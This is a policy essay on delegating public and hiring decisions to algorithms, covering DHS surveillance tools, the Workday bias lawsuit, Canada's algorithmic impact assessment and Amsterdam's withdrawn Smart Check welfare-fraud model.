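The warning about paralysis is serious: if officials spent ten minutes a month on each of 15 million people, the work would take 2.5 million hours a month, or about 16,700 full-time staff. But software could approve the clear cases, and officials could review only the people it was about to refuse for the first time or cut off. At ten minutes each, 500,000 such cases a month would take about 560 staff. The government could also fix some of the faults without hiring many people, for example by letting applicants upload evidence.

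### When "a human reviews it" is enough

The US Department of Homeland Security has relied on human review to keep some of its AI tools outside the government's stricter rules. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) criticises this practice. Froude is an analyst at Democracy Forward, a legal organisation that often challenges the Trump administration in court.

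A White House memorandum of April 2025 sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI. Agencies have to assess the system's effects, train staff and let people appeal, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on someone's rights or safety. The department listed several tools that the memorandum presumes to be high-impact, but said they did not qualify because officials did not rely fully on the outputs.

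One of these tools is a surveillance tower that scans the border and alerts agents when it detects something that is probably a person. The department says the tower "merely alerts" agents. Froude replies that the tower chooses what to flag and what to ignore, and that its alerts determine where agents go because agents can't watch the whole border themselves.

This is a good argument about the tower, because an agent who checks the image can dismiss an alert caused by a cow but can't respond to a person the tower never flagged. It is less clear that sending out agents has a significant effect on anyone's rights, because they still need legal grounds to arrest someone. Froude thinks even an encounter with armed agents can be significant for a migrant.

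Froude argues more generally that officials can't unsee an output, so it always becomes part of the basis for what they do. That may be true, but if it were enough to make a tool high-impact, every tool that an official looked at would qualify, and the word "principal" would have no purpose. The department says that officials don't rely fully on the output, but that isn't enough to show that the tool falls outside the definition, because an output can be a principal basis for a decision without being the only one.

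The British, European and American rules all depend on how much the human contributes, but they differ in who checks.

| Rule | When the stricter requirements apply | Who can test the agency's or company's answer |
|---|---|---|
| **UK, Article 22C** | No person was meaningfully involved | The data protection regulator and the courts |
| **EU, after SCHUFA** | The decision draws strongly on an automated score | Data protection regulators and the courts |
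| **US memorandum** | The output is a principal basis for the decision | Mainly the agency itself |

The last column probably matters more than the wording. Officials often add little when they review an algorithm's output, so an agency that classifies its own tools should have to show that its reviewers change some decisions. Homeland Security could publish how often agents reject alerts and how long they spend on each one.

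### Employers and the companies that sell them software

In American employment law, delegating hiring decisions to software can make the software's vendor liable as well as the employer. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, claiming that its hiring tools discriminated against him because he is black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he had applied.

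Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs, and it says that its customers make the hiring decisions. But federal discrimination law also covers an employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that employers had delegated to Workday the traditional hiring function of rejecting some applicants and recommending others. She distinguished this from selling a spreadsheet, whose maker takes no part in the decision because the employer chooses the criteria and applies them.

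If the evidence supports Mobley's account, Workday could be liable alongside the employers that used its tools. This makes sense, because the supplier may be the only company that can see or correct a pattern across hundreds of employers. The risk of liability also gives Workday a reason to insist that its tools only advise, as Homeland Security does about its own. The court will need to know what recruiters did with the recommendations. If they never opened the lowest-ranked applications, the software was rejecting people, even if the contract described it as advisory.

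In May 2025 Lin let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday in June 2026. Workday had also argued that California's civil rights laws didn't apply, although the company is based in the state. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge found this "odd" because it seemed to expose the company instead to the laws of all 50 states and of other countries. These rulings decide which claims can go ahead, but they don't establish that the software discriminated. A hundred rejections can't establish that either without data on other applicants.

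### Decisions that nobody may delegate

The laws described so far mostly regulate how someone delegates. Some writers also want to rule out delegating certain decisions at all.

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on American administrative law to address the narrow question of whether regulators and AI companies should let AI systems help design the rules for AI. Congress faces a similar problem when it gives power to an expert agency that knows more than Congress does and may pursue other aims. Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be explicit if it wants the agency to settle a question of major importance. Judges who can't assess an agency's technical conclusions can still check whether it considered the evidence and gave its true reasons. The public can comment on new rules. Caputo also concludes from administrative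 law that relying on others' expertise is often sensible.

He would therefore let an AI research and propose the level of risk at which a company must test its systems thoroughly, but might leave the final choice to an accountable person. For the most critical risk thresholds and for military use of autonomous AI, he suggests humans might have to design the rules themselves or closely direct the AI that designs them.

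Two of these lessons transfer less well than Caputo hopes. The Supreme Court has not struck down a statute for lacking an intelligible principle since 1935, and it has accepted principles as loose as "the public interest". An instruction to "refer suspicious claims but make allowances for vulnerable people" would easily pass. A requirement to give true reasons is more demanding, but language models' explanations often leave out things that influenced their answers. Caputo thinks that interpretability and monitoring a model's written reasoning could eventually offer a better guarantee of true reasons than we have with human agencies, but they don't yet.

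Engin and colleagues propose a firmer limit, which they call the Non-Delegable Core. It covers government decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or context-dependent moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance. They argue that a human with authority must take part in making these decisions, and that supervising from a distance or reviewing the output later isn't enough. In their view, these decisions are legitimate only if somebody who can bear responsibility makes them, even when an algorithm would decide just as well. They add that better systems make the problem worse, because officials find it harder to second-guess a system that is usually right.

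They answer three objections:

- Humans write the rules, so the resulting decisions are human ones. Engin and colleagues reply that these are decisions for which no rule written in advance is adequate.
- A second AI could oversee the first. They reply that this makes the chain of authority longer without ending it in a person.
- Algorithms can be more consistent than officials, and easier to inspect and contest. They accept this, but say that it improves the decisions without supplying anyone to answer for them.

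The first reply covers only part of the core. Some decisions affect fundamental rights but need very little judgment. For example, South Africa's constitution protects access to social assistance, but a person with no income clearly qualifies for the grant. Software could approve her today, and she would gain nothing by waiting for an official. The third reply leaves out the possibility that a named director could be accountable for a rule without deciding each case, as happens with any fixed formula.

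The proposal is much more persuasive for decisions that need moral judgment and can't be undone, such as whether to permanently remove a child from her parents. For other decisions that affect basic rights, a better rule would let software approve requests but require an official to consider each case before refusing it. An agency would still need to check the approvals for fraud, but a wrong approval usually does less harm than leaving someone without food. This rule wouldn't work when people compete for a fixed number of places, because approving one person then means refusing another.

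Engin and colleagues also apply the core to patterns that build up over many decisions. Each choice a social media company makes about what to remove or recommend may matter little, but millions of them can narrow what a society gets to discuss. Because no official could take part in every choice, Engin and colleagues call for an institution that monitors the overall pattern and has the power to correct it.

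Governments have said, in vague terms, that some military decisions must stay with people. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026), China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

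The 2026 statements cover far more decisions than the 2024 one, but they are much easier to satisfy. An officer who approves a list of targets every few seconds is involved in each decision but has no real control over it. Without an agreed written definition of control, neither government could show that the other had broken its commitment.

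## How to assess a delegation and when to withdraw it

Laws that require meaningful human involvement or a reasonable inquiry mostly leave agencies to work out what to check. Governments and researchers have written procedures for this, but some don't allow for the conclusion that an agency shouldn't use the algorithm.

### Procedures for assessing a delegation

The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), a memo for American state governments, recommends first asking whether to use AI at all. Nicole Ozer and Brady Hirsch, who wrote it, complain that too many leaders accept claims about AI's benefits and go straight to planning how to introduce it. Asking first matters because an agency that has already paid a supplier and trained its staff has a reason to defend the project.

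Canada's federal departments must complete a questionnaire, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, before they automate decisions about the public. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. A department adds up its risk points, then deducts 15 per cent if it has earned at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four impact levels, each covering about a quarter of the scale.

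Suppose a planned fraud-scoring system gets 98 risk points, or 58 per cent, which puts it at level III. With 61 mitigation points, just under 80 per cent, it stays at level III. With 62, it passes 80 per cent, and the resulting deduction lowers its risk score to 83.3 points, or 49 per cent, which is level II.

That drop removes major safeguards. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a level III system normally needs at least two expert reviewers, approval from the head of the department and a human to make each final decision. A level II system needs one reviewer and no special approval, and may decide cases without a human. One more mitigation point, perhaps for a better audit trail, could therefore remove the official from every decision. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the government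 amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing and senior officials' accountability. The tool still has the 80 per cent rule.

The instructions also tell departments that don't know an answer to pick the option with the lowest score. A system may therefore look safer if the department hasn't found out how long the effects of a wrong decision last. A department can use a system whatever its score, although at level IV the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, has to approve it.

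Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), proposes five conditions that a delegation must meet to be legitimate:

- **Authorisation:** people choose what to delegate and can take it back.
- **Bounded scope:** the system's authority has clear limits.
- **Intelligible oversight:** people can reconstruct what the system did and why.
- **Contestability:** people can interrupt, challenge or reverse its actions.
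- **Preservation of practical human capacities:** people stay able to supervise the work and judge it for themselves.

Mateescu has in mind people who ask an AI agent to book their travel or buy their tickets. They suffer from its mistakes themselves, so they have good reason to contest them. In a benefit agency, the director delegates the decisions but the claimant suffers from the mistakes, so the agency has to check separately whether the director and the claimant can contest them.

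The fifth condition is the most useful addition to Frimpong's four principles, none of which would stop an agency's staff from forgetting how to do the work. The evidence for it is still thin. Mateescu cites a survey of 666 people in which frequent users of AI tools did worse on critical thinking, but a survey can't show whether using the tools caused the difference.

| Procedure | What goes in | How people reach a result | What follows |
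|---|---|---|---|
| **Federation of American Scientists' advice** | The case for using AI at all | Officials' judgment | The agency goes ahead or doesn't |
| **Canada's assessment** | Answers to 106 questions | Points and a fixed formula | Binding requirements for that level |
| **Mateescu's five conditions** | Permissions, limits, logs, appeal routes and staff practice | A judgment on each condition | Nothing automatic |
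| **Frimpong's four principles** | Evidence on each principle | A judgment on each principle | Nothing automatic |

Canada's procedure is the only one here that imposes requirements. Its results are also easy to publish and compare. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives a score of 30 to a machine-learning system that helps manage a claims workload. That score is level I, so the department didn't have to get an expert review or notify claimants.

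### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam assessed its welfare-fraud model, Smart Check, more thoroughly than is usual and still withdrew it. Much of what outsiders know about the project comes from a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, reported in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025).

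When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can send it to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to replace the caseworker's initial review. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It forecast savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, since people who receive too much have to pay it back. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to prevent such debts rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

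The city also wanted to avoid repeating a national scandal. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a model that people can read because it adds up a separate contribution from each fact. It used 15 facts, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. It learned from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* adds that the model flagged any application scoring above 0.56.

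### Correcting one bias and finding another

The city measured bias by the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The first model wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 per cent of Dutch ones, a ratio of 1.3. Among applicants who needed no investigation, the figures were 43.9 and 25.9 per cent, a ratio of 1.7. The city's measure made the gap look smaller because it divided the mistakes by everyone in the group, including people the model was right to flag. A third measure showed bias against Dutch applicants, as 39.6 per cent of the flags on them were wrong, compared with 33.3 per cent of the flags on non-Dutch applicants.

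The city tested this model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The team then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and did the opposite among cases that hadn't. This nearly removed the nationality gap but widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

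The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which agencies rarely do before they launch an algorithm. The table shows which group each process wrongly flagged more often.

| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| **Caseworkers** | Dutch | Women |
| **First model** | Non-Dutch | Men |
| **Reweighted model, same test** | Roughly equal | Men |
| **Reweighted model, live pilot** | Dutch | Women |

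The live pilot reproduced the caseworkers' pattern. This may be because city employees decided which flags were wrong. If they tend to find less fault with Dutch applicants and women, they will judge flags on those groups wrong more often, whether a caseworker or the algorithm raised them. The city could have tested this by having employees judge files with names, sex and nationality removed.

### Objections and approvals

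The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. After three meetings, the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, told the city in March 2022 to stop, because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent and processing everyone's data to find them was disproportionate. The city responded to the council's criticism by cutting the number of variables and removing age, but continued the project.

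Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the reweighting could leave the model unfair to smaller groups. A model that treats migrants and women fairly on average can still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. He is right that nobody can test every combination, because the groups soon become too small. But tests of caseworkers' decisions have the same limit, so this is a stronger argument for checking any process repeatedly than for preferring caseworkers to algorithms.

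Elected city council members learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month the city had set for its launch. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it.

### What the pilot found

Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. According to Lighthouse Reports, it led to more investigations, but the applications it flagged were barely more likely to warrant investigation than those flagged under the old process. It wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men.

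The extra investigations came partly from a threshold that was set too low and would have been easy to raise. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people. Suppose the true rates were 50 and 7 per cent. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27, in the training data. Multiplying by the real odds of 0.07 to 0.93 gives about 0.096, which is a probability of 9 per cent. If scores were true probabilities, a threshold of 0.56 would treat a needless investigation as 1.3 times as bad as a missed error. Because the real probability at that score was about 9 per cent, the city was in effect treating a missed error as about ten times as bad as a needless investigation.

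Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, reports more favourably that in the final evaluation the model seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports deserves more weight on performance because it obtained and published results for each group, though the city ran the calculations.

"Inconclusive" seems a fair description of the evidence on bias. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men, or 10 per cent. A rate 22 per cent higher for women would mean 98 women were wrongly flagged. If the model treated both sexes equally, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15 per cent of the time. The city would have needed roughly 6,100 applications to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a gap at the usual significance level.

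Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months. Lighthouse Reports' dates imply that the 1,600 applications arrived in three months. At that rate, another year would have brought about 6,400 more, so his request was about right.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. He later said he would have found it "very difficult to justify" a pilot that showed enormous bias. The municipality had told the city's audit office in October that giving up algorithms altogether was neither possible nor desirable (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023), so he was not acting on a general objection to them. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

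### Smart Check on the four dimensions

| Dimension | Rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Intentionality** | Strong | Officials planned the project for years, registered it publicly and limited the pilot to a few months. Elected council members heard about it late. |
| **Interpretability** | Strong for officials and auditors, unproven for applicants | The city chose a readable model, published what it used and gave journalists several versions. No public evidence shows that flagged applicants learned which facts had counted against them. |
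| **Moral authorship** | Fairly strong | An official made each final decision, and a named alderman stopped the pilot and defended that choice in public. Nobody answered in the same way for the caseworkers' bias. |
| **Justice** | Strong effort, weak result | The city tested for bias and corrected it, but gaps reappeared in the pilot. The council that represented applicants had asked the city to stop. |

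Moral authorship and justice conflicted. Groot Wassink had good reason to stop the biased algorithm, because he would have had to answer for it. But applicants went back to caseworkers whose decisions the city had also found to be biased, and no politician expected to lose his job over that. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". People who answer only for new methods will tend to prefer old ones, even when the old ones are less fair.

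The requirements of justice also conflicted with each other. The city couldn't help non-Dutch applicants without widening the gap for parents, and it couldn't equalise its chosen measure without making the reliability of flags less equal across groups. The model was not neutral even though it left out nationality, and the team had to use nationality in the training weights to correct it.

The four dimensions also don't measure whether the system worked. Smart Check improved accuracy by 20 per cent in internal tests, but did no better than caseworkers in the pilot. If its error rates had been fairer, it would have rated well on all four dimensions despite this. An assessment needs a fifth dimension that compares the algorithm's performance on real cases with that of the process it would replace.

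A sixth heading should cover whether the task was worth doing. The Participation Council thought that 3 per cent fraud didn't justify scoring everybody. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. IJmker raised the possibility of hiring staff to talk to people instead. The project was financially defensible, because the forecast savings would have repaid the €535,000 in less than three months. But costing those alternatives in 2019 would have given the city a better comparison.

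### Setting the terms of withdrawal before launch

The pilot sensibly aimed to detect more unlawful applications, reduce false positives and bias, and make decisions easier to explain, but the published versions of these goals contain no figures. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, Groot Wassink stopped the pilot because the city couldn't be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. No process could provide that certainty, including the one the city went back to.

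A better test would compare the algorithm with its alternative. The first benefit agency's resolution could provide that the score will lapse unless investigations based on it find fraud clearly more often than those caseworkers choose, and its wrongful investigations are spread at least as evenly as theirs. The resolution should also specify what happens if the results are unclear. The director might allow one extension with a fixed end date, during which the agency must run the score without acting on it.

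Amsterdam had already used this kind of test in 2022, when employees checked flagged applications without consequences for the applicants. Stopping the live pilot was right, because the model was causing more investigations with little benefit. Ending all development is harder to justify, because another year of testing in the background, with a higher threshold, would have harmed nobody and might have shown whether the model was any good. The city could still reasonably have decided it had better uses for the staff.

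To do this, an agency needs a comparison group from the same period. Accounts of Smart Check differ on whether there was one. The Pulitzer Center article says that a human reviewed the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process, which made comparison impossible. If there was no comparison group, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' results on earlier applicants, and a change in who applied could look like a change in the model's performance.

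The first agency could avoid this by setting aside a random fifth of claims and letting caseworkers choose which of those to investigate. Investigators shouldn't know who or what selected each claim.

### Expiry dates and staff who can still do the work

Canadian departments must review their assessments on a schedule, but a system keeps running if the review is late. Smart Check's pilot had an end date, so its supporters had to justify continuing it.

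An expiry date is only a credible threat if the agency can manage without the algorithm. Amsterdam could, because its caseworkers had been doing the job until a few months earlier. The second agency's caseworkers are out of practice, so its director would probably renew the score even if it performed badly. Canada's directive requires plans for keeping services going if a higher-impact system becomes unavailable. These plans are mainly meant for breakdowns, but an agency could also use them to rehearse a withdrawal by switching the score off for one week every few months. If the backlog doubles in that week, the director has learned that the agency would struggle to use its right to revoke the delegation.

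Work on the comparison group would also keep caseworkers in practice. The agency should rotate it among all of them, or most will lose basic skills such as reading a payslip.

Decision-makers who withdraw an algorithm should also leave a useful record. *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, marks the model as out of use. But as of its last change in September 2025, it still contains the claim that the model assesses applications better than staff and treats most groups more equally, and it omits what the pilot found. Another city that reads the entry could easily decide to build the same kind of model.

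Amsterdam did plan to look at its remaining process. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a draft letter from the alderman to the city council, apparently written in mid-2024, describes a pilot that would add random checks to those that staff choose, to see whether bias affects their choices. This is a good design. The city had also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

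### Whether assessments change decisions

Smart Check gives some evidence that assessments change how agencies build a system. The Participation Council's criticism led the city to remove variables, and the bias test led it to reweight the data. Smart Check gives weaker evidence that assessments change whether an agency goes ahead. The city completed assessments of privacy, human rights and the use of AI, and launched the pilot anyway. It ended the pilot only after it had results from real applicants. A few weeks earlier, De Zwart had advised the city to end the project, but his advice, the results and the fear of a scandal were all reasons to stop, so nobody can tell which was decisive.

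Canada's published assessments also can't show how well the procedure stops bad projects. Departments publish their final results just before a system goes into use, so a project dropped at the design stage because of its assessment may leave no public record. Counting only published assessments would therefore understate the procedure's effectiveness.

Outsiders often can't see the assessments. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, asked the ten largest Dutch municipalities for the impact assessments of their algorithms. Eight missed the legal deadline for responding.

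A government could test at little cost whether assessments change a department's plans. Before each assessment, the department would record what it plans to build, how much authority the system will have and when it will launch. An auditor could then compare those plans with what the department did, including any projects it dropped. If the plans rarely change, the government should spend less on questionnaires and more on pilots with comparison groups.
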